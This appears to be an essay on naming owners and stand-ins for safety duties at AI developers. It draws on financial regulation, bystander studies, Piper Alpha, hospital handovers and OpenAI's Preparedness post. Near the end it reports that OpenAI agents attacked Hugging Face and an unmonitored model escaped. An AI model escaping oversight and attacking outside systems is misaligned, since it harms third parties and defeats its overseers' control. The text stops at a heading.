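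The law firm Linklaters puts the number of open investigations at about 0.02% of senior posts. Some respondents told the Treasury that so few cases weakened the deterrent. But City AM's *Number of FCA complaints about bosses ‘suspiciously’ low* reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a podcast that standards had improved without much aggressive enforcement. The low number of investigations is consistent with both views. Hickman and Brener's interviewees seemed to care little about the lack of cases, except for the signal it sent.

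If the regime does change behaviour, fines probably account for only a small part of the change. More of it may come from the regulator's habit of asking which manager is responsible for fixing a problem. About 70% of the PRA's own supervisors said in 2019 that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Without any new law, a company's board could ask its head of safeguards who is responsible for fixing a problem, but it could not bar someone from senior jobs across a whole industry, as regulators can.

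### Strangers in an emergency

The usual scientific argument for naming one person is that people do less when they share a responsibility, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In the best-known experiment, which John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968, students at New York University each sat alone in a room and discussed college life over an intercom. They then heard a recording of what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of the students who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62% when they thought one other person was listening, and to 31% when they thought there were four others.

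If bystanders act independently, a victim is about as likely to get help from a group as from one person, though this result is often taken to show that groups are worse. When two people each help with a probability of 62%, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.38² = 86%. With five people at 31%, it is 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84%.

Groups did much worse when people could watch each other. In another 1968 experiment, Latané and Darley let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. With three students in the room, somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups. If each of the three had independently had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would have done so in 98% of the groups. Each student apparently took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. The situation seems similar when 12 engineers in a chat channel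 can all see that nobody has reacted to an alert.

Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011) later combined results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly modest amount. The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies and when the bystanders were not strangers.

Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. But a street fight is hard to misread, while the suspicious accounts in the invented case could belong to a terrorist or a biology class. That ambiguity makes the case more like the smoke experiment.

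### From strangers to appointed owners

The 1968 bystander experiments are weak evidence of whether a safety team would ignore an alarm. Unlike those bystanders, employees have training, a contract and colleagues they will see again, and they face the same kind of alert every week. Three smaller studies are more relevant because they varied who was responsible or whom the request addressed.

Thomas Moriarty (1975) staged thefts on a New York beach. An actor left a radio on his blanket, and a second actor walked off with it. Of the people sitting nearby, 95% intervened when the first actor had asked them to watch his things, compared with 20% when he had only exchanged a few words with them.

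Roy Baumeister and colleagues (1988) assigned participants to be either the leader of a group or an ordinary member. When another member seemed to be choking, 80% of the leaders went to help, compared with 35% of the others. Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam (2002) emailed a simple question to people at a university. Recipients who got the message individually answered more often, and more helpfully, than those who could see that it had gone to five people.

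These are small studies of single, brief events, and none followed anyone through a year of false alarms. But the results all go in the same direction, and the differences in the first two studies are large. They are the best evidence that a named owner helps with an ongoing duty such as monitoring.

The ordinary members of Baumeister's groups could reasonably leave matters to the leader, which suggests what happens when a named owner is absent. If a misuse team has learned that the head of safeguards decides whether to block accounts, the analysts may wait longer to act when she doesn't respond than they would if the team had always shared the decision. So if naming one person has a strong effect, a stand-in is more necessary, and where there is no stand-in, there is some reason to prefer shared duties.

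### Answering to someone for a judgement

A gate decision requires careful judgement more than quick action, so experiments on accountability are the better guide to it. In these experiments, researchers typically tell some participants that they will have to justify their decisions to someone else. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this work in 1999 and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under particular conditions. People must know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, and they should not know their audience's opinion. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, and judge how people reached the decision more than the outcome.

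In an experiment by Tetlock (1983), participants read evidence in a criminal case, and most gave too much weight to whatever came first. Those who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict avoided this, but those who learned it only afterward did not. Similarly, a stand-in who learns the day before a release that she is responsible for it has already skimmed the test results without expecting to answer for them.

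Who the owner answers to also matters. Tetlock and colleagues (1989) found that people who knew their audience's opinion tended to shift towards it, and that people who had already committed to a position spent their effort defending it. A safety officer who answers to a chief executive with a launch date may therefore shift towards the chief executive's view, and may defend her earlier decision when she reviews a model she approved last spring.

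In an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992), participants who expected to be judged on how they made their decisions were less inclined to put more money into a failing product than those who expected to be judged on results. This is a reason to judge stand-ins' decisions in light of the time and information they had, as the accountability agreement sketched earlier does.

Naming an owner may not make a company more careful about every risk. In a study by Tetlock and Richard Boettger (1994), participants playing drug regulators were stricter about a new drug than about an equally risky one already on sale, and accountability widened the gap. Accountable participants were also more likely to postpone the decision or pass it on when they could. A named owner might similarly hold back a new model for good reasons but leave an old one with a similar flaw running, because nobody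 would ask her to explain a decision she hadn't made.

Half of the firms in the PRA's survey said the regime had increased risk aversion. That may be welcome in a safety role if the owner is avoiding risks to the public and not just to herself.

### Scapegoats, silence and unwilling candidates

Opponents of naming individuals predict that named people will take the blame for other people's decisions and keep their doubts off the record, and that good candidates will refuse the job.

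There is some evidence that a named person can take too much of the blame for a shared failure. In 2018 a failed computer migration locked many customers of the British bank TSB out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure that a supplier was ready. He was responsible for that, but the board had also approved the migration, and no other executive was fined. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes a similar pattern in accidents involving automation, where the nearest human operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" and takes the blame for a system that others designed. The head of safeguards at an AI developer could easily be blamed in the same way.

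The enforcement record does not suggest that regulators look for scapegoats, since 28 of 30 closed investigations ended in no formal action. British law also requires regulators to show that a manager failed to take reasonable steps, so they cannot penalise her merely because a disaster happened while she was in charge. When the PRA fined the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank £118,808, it noted that it had written to him in July 2018 about weaknesses in risk management and that his failings had continued until May 2020, according to Mondaq's *Second Fine By PRA For Breach Of Senior Manager Conduct Rules*. Nobody can tell from official figures how many managers quietly lost their jobs for someone else's mistake. The best protection is to give the owner enough power to prevent what she could be blamed for, such as the power to refuse a release, so that it is fair to ask why she didn't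 use it.

The prediction looks mostly wrong about records. Interviewees reported clearer documentation, and UK Finance's *SMCR* relays complaints from managers that the regime had led to too much recording of decisions. But longer records can be less candid. Hickman and Brener (2024), in *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, heard of managers who would "lawyer up" to protect themselves, and of employers who wrote vague references for departing staff because they feared being sued. People seem more willing to record the steps they took than anything that reflects badly on a person.

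Fear of blame may also lead people to hide problems. Amy Edmondson (1996) found that hospital nursing teams with more open leadership reported more medication errors, apparently because they were less afraid to admit them, though her study covered only a few units. An owner's notes are most valuable to a stand-in when they include her doubts, so a company would be unwise to punish her for recording them.

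Recruitment has suffered little. In the PRA's survey, 83% of firms said the regime had not made any senior post hard to fill, and Hickman and Brener found no support for stories of candidates demanding "danger money". The exceptions are more relevant to AI. Some firms struggled to recruit chief risk officers and heads of operations because the duties were so broad, and some found it hard to attract technology specialists from outside finance, though high demand for their skills was part of the reason. All of this evidence comes from employers and insiders, and nobody surveyed the people who turned the jobs down.

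### A trial with planted alerts

British regulators may soon inadvertently let researchers compare firms that must keep a responsibilities map with firms that need not. According to Katten, the regulators' October 2026 proposals would abolish nine prescribed responsibilities. National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026) adds that financial intermediaries would face the stricter "Enhanced" rules only above £75 million in revenue, up from £45 million. Researchers could track complaints and rule breaches at firms with revenue of £60 million, which would no longer need a map, and at firms with £90 million, which still would. But there may be too few of these firms for a clear answer, and many might keep their maps anyway.

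A randomised trial would be more convincing. Several AI developers could pool 40 monitoring teams and randomly assign half of them a named owner who is responsible for every urgent alert. In the other half, the members of each team would share that responsibility. Over three months, researchers would plant 20 realistic misuse alerts in each team's queue and record how many the team resolved correctly within 30 minutes.

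To detect an improvement from 80% to 90% with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the trial would need about 196 alerts in each group if all alerts were independent. Because alerts that reach the same team are not independent, it would need more. Assuming 20 alerts per team and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, it would need 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many, or about 382 alerts from roughly 20 teams in each group.

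In a second phase, the researchers would send all the named owners home for two weeks without warning and plant another 20 alerts per team. Each team that shares the duty would also lose one experienced member, so that every team was equally short-handed. Half of the owners would have a named stand-in. With only 10 teams in each half, this phase could reliably detect only a large difference, such as 75% versus 90%.

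If the teams with a named owner did no better in the first phase than the teams that shared the work, a developer could share its monitoring duties and spend less on backup for the owner. If they did better until the owner left, then did worse than the teams that had always shared the work, naming an owner without a stand-in would not be worth the risk. Releases are too rare for this kind of test, but the same staff could review mock release files with planted flaws, some as named signatories and others as committee members.

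## Whether stand-ins work when they are needed

In theory, a stand-in greatly reduces the time a safeguard goes uncovered. Suppose the owner and her stand-in are each unavailable 5% of the time, and their absences are unrelated. Both are then unavailable 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. In a year of 250 eight-hour working days, the safeguard is uncovered for about five hours, compared with 12.5 days without a stand-in.

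If an owner and a stand-in are each unavailable 5% of the time, and their absences are independent, both are unavailable 0.25% of the time. But some absences have a shared cause, such as a flu outbreak, a failed login system or a reorganisation. If a tenth of each person's absences are shared, these account for 0.5% of the time, and each person is separately unavailable for another 4.5%. Both are then unavailable about 0.005 + 0.045² = 0.70% of the time, nearly three times the figure for independent absences. Adding a third person who is exposed to the same events lowers the time when nobody is available only to 0.005 + 0.045³ = 0.51%, and adding more colleagues cannot bring it below 0.5%.

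Reliability engineers use much the same calculation for backup pumps and generators, and call the shared fraction the beta factor. Reducing that fraction can help more than adding people. If only a twentieth of absences were shared, two people would both be missing 0.0025 + 0.0475² = 0.48% of the time, slightly less than for three people in the previous example. A company could lower the fraction to that level by choosing a stand-in from another site, with a different manager and a separate way of logging in.

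The calculation also assumes that an available stand-in can do the job. If she cannot do it a third of the times she is needed and available, the safeguard lacks a capable person for 0.70 + (5 − 0.70) ÷ 3 = 2.1% of the time. The percentages are invented, but they suggest that a company with one unprepared stand-in should train her before it looks for a second.

### When a backup makes people less careful

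After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) argued that more guards could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons. First, a single fault can defeat several layers of protection, and every new guard might be the insider who helps the attackers. Second, guards may shirk because they expect someone else to be watching. Third, managers who feel safer may take bigger risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

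Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested Sagan's mechanisms in a computer simulation of a simple security system that kept adding guards. Common faults could make the system less secure as it grew. Shirking mostly wasted the extra guards, though it also made the common faults worse. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it made the system easier for a common fault to defeat. The simulation can only show that these mechanisms are possible, because its author chose how much the guards shirk.

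Shirking would probably waste effort more often than it would do harm. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 90% of the serious flaws in a model's test results. Two equally careful reviewers working independently would miss only 0.1² = 1%. If each relaxed and caught 70%, together they would miss 9%, hardly better than the 10% missed by one careful reviewer. They would do worse than one careful reviewer only if each caught less than about 68%.

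An owner and her stand-in work at different times, so they have less chance to shirk in this way than two guards on the same shift. Diffusion of responsibility is more likely to affect how they prepare. The owner may put off writing her notes because her deputy knows the system, and the deputy may not read the test results because the owner does. Nobody notices these gaps until the owner is away. Overcompensation is also easy to imagine at an AI developer, where managers might no longer avoid launches during the owner's holidays once the plan names a deputy.

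### Command on Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil and gas platform run by Occidental Petroleum. Explosions and fire destroyed it on the night of July 6, 1988, and 167 people died. A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen found failures that began with a routine shift change.

At about 9:45 p.m. a pump on the Piper Alpha platform stopped, and the night crew apparently tried to start the second one. Drawing on Cullen's findings, Macleod and Richardson explain in *Piper Alpha* that the crew knew the second pump was awaiting maintenance, but probably did not know that the day's workers had also removed its pressure relief valve. A separate permit recorded the missing valve, but it was in the safety office, where staff filed permits by trade rather than location, and the lead operators did not go through suspended permits at shift change. Flammable liquid leaked from a loosely fitted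 cover and exploded at about 10 p.m. A rigger's death ten months earlier had already exposed the platform's poor handovers.

The explosion badly damaged the control room, which stood beside the gas equipment, and made the radio room unusable. The fire pumps could normally start automatically, but the crew routinely switched them to manual while divers were in the sea, to avoid sucking a diver into an intake. So someone had to go to the pumps to start them. Smoke and fire kept everyone away, and no water from the platform's own system reached the flames.

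Piper Alpha's installation manager, who was in command, survived the first explosion but did not order an evacuation. Many of the crew gathered in the accommodation block, as they had been trained to do. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha case history*, 81 people died there of smoke inhalation while waiting for instructions that never came. Survivors got out on their own initiative, some by climbing down ropes or jumping into the sea. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that Cullen had concluded that deaths in the block might have been significantly fewer if someone had told people to escape by whatever means they could (Hansard, 1990).

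Nobody took over from the platform's manager when he was alive and present but giving no useful orders, so the trigger for replacing him failed. A deputy who is waiting for the owner to be absent could hesitate in the same way. Cullen also found that neither the workers nor the managers on the platform had adequate training for a major emergency.

On the neighbouring platforms, authority was the main problem. Claymore and Tartan sent oil into the same pipeline as Piper Alpha. A valve on Piper Alpha's line apparently failed to close tightly, so their oil flowed backwards into the fire. According to the timeline in *Piper Alpha* (2024), slides from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, a nearby ship had confirmed the explosion to Claymore's manager by 10:15 p.m., but he told his staff to keep pumping. Tartan began to shut down its oil production at about 10:40 and Claymore at about 11:00.

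British law already required a registered manager to be in charge of each platform, but according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, the neighbouring crews did not feel able to stop production without instructions from shore. Stopping would have cost their employers a lot of money if the fire had turned out to be minor. Giving stand-ins formal authority does little if they expect to get into trouble for using it.

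Macleod and Richardson think that closing the oil lines would probably have made a difference, but that nobody could have emptied the connecting gas lines quickly enough. They consider the platform doomed once the first gas line burst at about 10:20, so an order to stop the oil at 10:15 may already have been too late. A rule that neighbouring platforms must stop pumping whenever they lost contact with Piper Alpha could have stopped the oil early in the 20 minutes between the first explosion and the burst. It would also have stopped production during some harmless radio faults, so the companies might have resisted it before 1988.

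The government's offshore safety section was also short of staff. In the parliamentary debate on the report, the opposition MP Frank Dobson said that nine of the section's 46 jobs had been vacant at the time of the disaster. Wakeham did not dispute the figure and said that recruiting was difficult. *Learning from the Piper Alpha accident* (Paté-Cornell, 1993) traced most of the errors behind the fire to the organisation and its procedures and culture, which is a reason not to blame the installation manager alone.

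The disaster changed what companies looked for in a platform manager. *Selecting Managers for a Hazardous Environment* reports on interviews at 38 British oil and gas companies about how they chose, trained and assessed these managers, especially for their ability to take command in a serious emergency. Anyone who might have to stand in for the manager needs the same assessment.

### A Defense Secretary in intensive care

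In January 2024 the US Department of Defense was much better prepared for an absence than Piper Alpha had been. By law, the deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, was to act for the Defense Secretary, Lloyd Austin, if he could not, and she had secure communications with her even on holiday. The transfer of authority still went wrong when Austin fell seriously ill after treatment for prostate cancer. The department's *Unclassified Summary of 30-Day Review* (2024) describes most of what happened.

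| Date in January 2024 | Austin | Hicks |
|---|---|---|
| 1, evening | Enters hospital by ambulance | On leave in Puerto Rico, without his powers |
| 2, afternoon | In critical care | Receives his powers, but nobody tells her he is in hospital |
| 4 | Still in hospital | Learns where he is |
| 5, evening | Takes his powers back | Gives them up |
| 6 and 8 | Has procedures under moderate sedation | Does not receive his powers |

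The decision to transfer Austin's authority was slow and improvised. His military assistants decided that a transfer was necessary only after he had moved to critical care, where they could not be sure of reaching him in time. The department had no established method for deciding on an unplanned transfer. Medical privacy law stopped doctors from speaking candidly to the staff, who were also reluctant to pry. That morning Austin had received several drugs that could affect his thinking, according to the Washington Examiner's *Austin transferred power after taking meds that could affect cognitive function*. For some hours, then, he may have been unfit to use his authority or to judge whether he should give it up.

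The next failure was in passing on information. Hicks had the Secretary's powers for about two days before anyone told her that he was in hospital. Until then, she could not know how long she would be in charge, whether Austin could answer a question, or whether she ought to fly back to Washington. The White House was also unaware until the national security adviser found out on January 4, and Congress did not learn until January 5.

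The staff were repeating what they had done before, so more practice would not have helped. The Washington Times (2025) reports that on December 22 Austin had passed "certain authorities" to Hicks for about 36 hours during planned surgery, also without telling her why. That transfer had gone smoothly, so it gave them no reason to change the procedure.

The return of authority had a similar weakness, because Austin himself decided when to resume his duties. The inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, found that Austin did not consider transferring his authority again for the procedures on January 6 and 8, according to CBS News. Those absences were short and predictable, so they should have been the easiest to cover.

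Military Times (2025) reports that the inspector general found no adverse consequences for the department's operations, but concluded that the risks had "increased unnecessarily". The case therefore illustrates how a transfer can fail, but it is poor evidence of how much harm results. The department's own review found no sign that anyone had meant to conceal the illness, although ABC News' *Austin failed to tell Congress or the White House about his health* points out that Austin's subordinates conducted the review.

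The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of Responsibilities and Actions Related to the Secretary of Defense's Hospitalizations* (2025) made 20 recommendations, including involving more people in the decision to transfer authority. The department had begun to change before the review was published. When Austin returned to the hospital on February 11, 2024, the department told Hicks, the White House, Congress and the public the same day.

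An AI developer could keep the owner's diagnosis private, since the stand-in does not need it, and still tell her when the cover starts, whether she can reach the owner, how long the absence will probably last, and who else knows about it.

### Structured handovers in hospitals

Hospital doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift, so researchers can study many stand-ins in hospitals. Communication breakdowns are the leading root cause of the most serious incidents American hospitals report to their accrediting body, according to *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs*.

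I-PASS is a fixed order for handing over a patient. The departing doctor gives the severity of the illness, a summary of the patient, a list of things to do, and a plan for what might go wrong. The receiving doctor then repeats the main points in her own words, so the departing doctor can correct a misunderstanding before going home.

Amy Starmer and colleagues (2014) tested a package that combined this order with training, a written handover tool and regular observation by senior doctors. The trial covered 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada, in the six months before and six months after each hospital introduced the package.

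| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Unpreventable harm barely changed, which suggests the hospitals had not simply started to admit healthier patients. The spoken handover took about two and a half minutes per patient before and after, so the improvement did not depend on longer conversations.

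The trial had no comparison hospitals that went without the package over the same months, so something else could have improved care. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. Because the hospitals introduced all parts of the package together, it is unclear how much the fixed order contributed compared with the training or the observation by senior doctors.

Starmer and colleagues (2023) later studied the programme at 32 hospitals, most treating adults or children in general wards. Harmful events linked to handovers fell by 47%. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker because trainee doctors reported the events themselves and knew their hospital had adopted the programme.

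Smaller studies also found that handovers improved, but their evidence of benefit to patients is less clear. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handovers and found improvements in eight of nine elements that lasted 18 months. It found no significant difference in readmissions or several complications, though such events may be too rare, or depend too little on handovers, for a study of that size to detect a change. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, an audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, found that every element of the handover improved despite shortages and divided records.

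Getting people to keep using a handoff format is difficult. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls continued compliance the programme's most evident limitation, and cites a 2016 study in which an electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. Most of the evidence comes from trainees, whose supervisors can insist on a format. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* notes that it is less certain whether experienced physicians will keep using the tool. Heads of safety at AI developers are more like experienced physicians than trainees.

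The biggest limit of these results for contingency planning is that both doctors are present at a shift change, while an owner in intensive care cannot correct her stand-in's summary. Piper Alpha's night crew had the same difficulty because the men who had removed the valve were no longer on shift. The results therefore support holding structured handovers while the owner is well, perhaps once a month, in which the stand-in repeats back the state of each safeguard.

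### Software projects that lose their main developers

Open-source software offers a rare chance to see what happens when the person who knows a system leaves for good. Anyone can read and copy the code, and the public record shows who wrote each part and when they stopped contributing.

A software project's "truck factor" is the smallest number of people whose departure would cripple it. Guilherme Avelino and colleagues (2016) estimated it for 133 popular projects on GitHub. Their method identifies each file's main authors, then removes the most prolific authors one at a time until more than half of the files have no main author left. In 65% of the projects, this took only one or two departures. Developers from 67 projects commented on the estimates, and only about half fully or partly agreed with the number for their own project. The method therefore probably exaggerates some of the danger,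 since someone who has never edited a file may still be able to maintain it.

Avelino and colleagues (2019) then found that 315 of 1,932 popular projects (16%) had lost all of these key developers. New developers took over 128 of them (about 41%), and the other 187 did not recover. Popular projects should attract successors more easily than obscure ones. But some of the failures may not matter, because a finished program can need little further work.

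The people who rescued projects did so mostly because they used the software themselves, and many had seen the risk of abandonment when they began to contribute. Their main difficulties were finding the time and getting permission to change the official copy. Without that permission, even someone who could read all the code could not publish a correction. A deputy at an AI developer who understands the misuse filter but cannot log in to adjust it would have the same problem.

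A company can pay someone to take over, which volunteers usually cannot, so its chance of keeping a safeguard running should be better than 41%. But few companies would accept even a 20% chance of losing a safeguard when one employee resigns.

Giving out access freely is also risky. Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool in most Linux systems, largely alone. In 2022 several accounts that now look fake complained about slow progress and pressed him to share control. They kept up the pressure after he said he had mental health problems. He eventually shared control with a helpful contributor who used the name Jia Tan, and in early 2024 that contributor released versions containing a backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating why some logins took about half a second too long. An exhausted owner under pressure will find it hard to vet a successor,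 which is a reason to choose one early, while there is time to check them.

### The hospital case again

In the invented case, the developer has a three-week deputy, a sick head of safeguards and a release due on Thursday. Under the accountability agreement outlined earlier, the incident lead on shift would handle the alerts instead of the deputy, and the head of cyber-misuse safeguards would handle the release. Evidence from oil platforms, hospitals and software changes the assessment of both arrangements.

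| What a stand-in needs | The three-week deputy | The stand-ins in the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A clear signal that she is in charge | None, unless someone calls her | After 30 minutes for alerts; for the release, as soon as the head reports in |
| Knowledge of unfinished work | What she has picked up in three weeks | Notes up to a month old |
| Authority that colleagues will respect | Uncertain | Written, with limits |
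| Working access | Unknown | Checked once a year |
| Practice | None | Constant for alerts, rare for releases |
| Protection from whatever removed the owner | Little, as she is in the same team | Better, but the same company and login system |

The agreement handles authority well, provided that staff believe they have it. An incident lead who phones the head of product before blocking the accounts would be acting like the crews who waited for instructions from shore. The chief executive could help by stating in writing that nobody will suffer for blocking an account in good faith, and by thanking the first person who does so and turns out to be wrong.

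Lack of practice is a bigger problem for the release than for the alerts. If the developer releases a model every month and the head is away 5% of the time, the stand-in would sign an average of 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 releases a year, or one every 20 months. By then she would probably have forgotten where to find the test results. The developer could let the stand-in handle every fourth release while the head watches, which would give her three a year. The head could point out a misread test, and both would learn whether the notes made sense to someone else.

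Monthly notes cannot cover accounts that the monitoring system flagged overnight, so the alert should include what a doctor would put in a good handover: how urgent the case is, what the accounts have asked, what staff have already done, and what to do if the same users open new accounts. The incident lead can confirm the summary with the analyst finishing the night shift, which takes a few minutes and does not require the head.

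The agreement also needs a better rule for the head's return. It lets her suspend a stand-in's approval as soon as she is back, which is fairly safe even if she is still unwell, because a mistaken suspension only delays a release. But before she can approve releases or unblock the accounts again, someone else should confirm that she is fit to do so. She should also hand over those powers again for any later procedure that needs sedation.

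The annual access check is too infrequent, since passwords expire and employees change teams. A stand-in could test her access in five minutes a month by opening the latest results and suspending a dummy account. If the company's login system failed, the head, the incident lead and the head of cyber-misuse safeguards would all lose access, so at least one of them needs a way into the filter that does not rely on that system.

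## What happened when safety posts at AI companies changed hands or stood empty

AI companies seldom publish who covers for an absent safety lead. OpenAI's Head of Preparedness post has changed hands often enough to show how a company manages when it arranges its own cover. The holder leads the testing of new models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and helps decide what protections a release needs.

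### The Head of Preparedness since 2023

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023 under Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor.

| Date | Change | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | OpenAI moves Madry to research on AI reasoning, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela takes over | Press report |
| About March 24, 2025 | Candela leaves the role | His LinkedIn post three weeks later |
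| December 27, 2025 | Sam Altman advertises the post | His post on X |
| February 3, 2026 | OpenAI appoints Dylan Scandinaro | Altman's post on X |
| End of July 2026 | Senior staff in other teams take over biological and cyber risk | Press report in August |

The first handover left no known gap. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, Candela took over the team in July 2024 and a colleague, Tejal Patwardhan, ran it day to day. But a former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all", so the company could have filled the post promptly and still lost Madry's influence.

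Candela, by contrast, left the role to become an intern on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. He wrote on LinkedIn in mid-April 2025 that he had made the move three weeks earlier because he wanted to write code again. Altman welcomed Scandinaro in a post dated February 3, 2026, which VOI's *OpenAI Hires Former Anthropic Employee as Head of Preparedness* reproduces. The role therefore had no permanent holder for about 316 days.

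Altman advertised the job after 278 of those days, at $555,000 a year plus equity, and announced a hire 38 days later. A shortage of candidates seems unlikely to explain most of the gap, unless OpenAI had already been searching privately. If a British bank's chief risk officer had moved as suddenly, the bank would have had until mid-June 2025 to apply for approval of a successor.

OpenAI's head of preparedness post had been empty for nine months when the company advertised it. A reader relying on *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) would think it had been empty for 17 months, because the article names Madry as the previous head and does not mention Candela.

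### A vacancy or a reorganisation

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) describes the post as lacking "a dedicated permanent head" during this period. OpenAI described the same months as a reorganisation. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had spread the preparedness work across several teams and put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led the group for two months, was deciding which protections models needed.

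OpenAI also had a more senior safety executive throughout the gap, Johannes Heidecke. He ran safety systems, the larger department that included preparedness, and his work covered the tests for dangerous capabilities. Candela had helped prepare the second version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published about three weeks after he left the role.

The releases during the gap give some support to OpenAI's account. A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and risks, usually published when the model is released. "High" is the level at which OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards.

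| Release | Date in 2025 | Weeks since Candela's move | OpenAI's published assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 14 | 3 | No system card |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 16 | 3 | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent | July 17 | 16 | Treated as High for biological and chemical risk |
| gpt-oss | August 5 | 19 | Below High |
| GPT-5 | August 7 | 19 | Reasoning version treated as High for biological and chemical risk |
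| GPT-5.2 | December 11 | 37 | Treated as High for biological and chemical risk |

In its system cards for o3 and o4-mini and for gpt-oss, OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and found the models below the High threshold, but it does not name the people who took part. The gpt-oss decision was especially important because OpenAI could not recall the model's weights once it published them. OpenAI's researchers first trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it, and the group reviewed the results from that version too.

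ChatGPT agent was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for biological risk, so the company began applying its stricter biological safeguards while the Preparedness post was empty. This suggests that someone was still looking after the framework.

The vacancy is a poor explanation for OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a system card. OpenAI told reporters that the model was not at the frontier and did not need one. Two months earlier, while Candela was still in the role, the company had released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the tool's safety report. Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report that spring.

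OpenAI's job listing is better evidence that something was missing. The new head would lead the technical strategy behind the framework, develop scenarios of how models might cause harm, set risk thresholds and decide when a release needed more safeguards. If Agarwal and the separate teams had covered all of this comfortably, OpenAI would have had little reason to pay someone $555,000 to do it. The work may simply have outgrown them, since OpenAI warned that December that some upcoming models could present a high cybersecurity risk.

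The release reviews probably continued while nobody had enough time for the longer-term work of deciding which dangers to test for next. Spreading the work also makes omissions harder for staff to notice. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures at OpenAI was so divided that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

### The people who had provided cover also left

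Scandinaro had worked on Anthropic's technical staff and, before that, as a product manager at Google DeepMind, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast': Sam Altman hires ex- Anthropic engineer*. Altman wrote that he would "sleep better tonight" and that the two of them would make changes across the whole company. Scandinaro had little time to settle in. OpenAI had recently disclosed a high cybersecurity rating for a new coding model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Other people had presumably made that assessment.

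Within six months the organisation around him changed. Heidecke left in July 2026, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports, and OpenAI named Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems while it looked for a permanent successor. Agarwal left the same month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The executive above the empty post and the committee chair who had handled its governance were both gone, though Agarwal may no longer have been chair by then, since the position rotates.

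The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes the company as saying that its research leaders for cyber, biological and self-improvement risks all report to Jain. Scandinaro reportedly now concentrates on self-improving AI. It is unclear whether OpenAI still has a Head of Preparedness in the original sense. If it doesn't, Scandinaro held the post for less time than it was empty.

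The new structure has named owners, and biological and cyber risk need different expertise. But OpenAI identified Jain as the owners' manager only after the Financial Times report, and Jain had started as a temporary replacement. A resignation from that post would affect all three subjects at once.

Jain's department is now part of an organisation led by Mia Glaese, Vice President of Research and Safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that this arrangement would give safety teams an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics quoted by The Next Web think the arrangement will make it harder to delay a product. Since Glaese also oversees research, she would be an awkward choice for the independent monitor in the EU code, though OpenAI may have given that role to someone else.

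The safety post was filled when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July. Scandinaro had held it for about five months, and the reported break-up of his team came weeks later, so this upheaval does not seem to explain the attack. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

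OpenAI has since required monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring takes roughly 20% extra computing, and whoever owns the safeguard has to defend using that much to colleagues who would rather use it for training. A stand-in who expects to hold the job for a few weeks could find that difficult.

### The model OpenAI did not release

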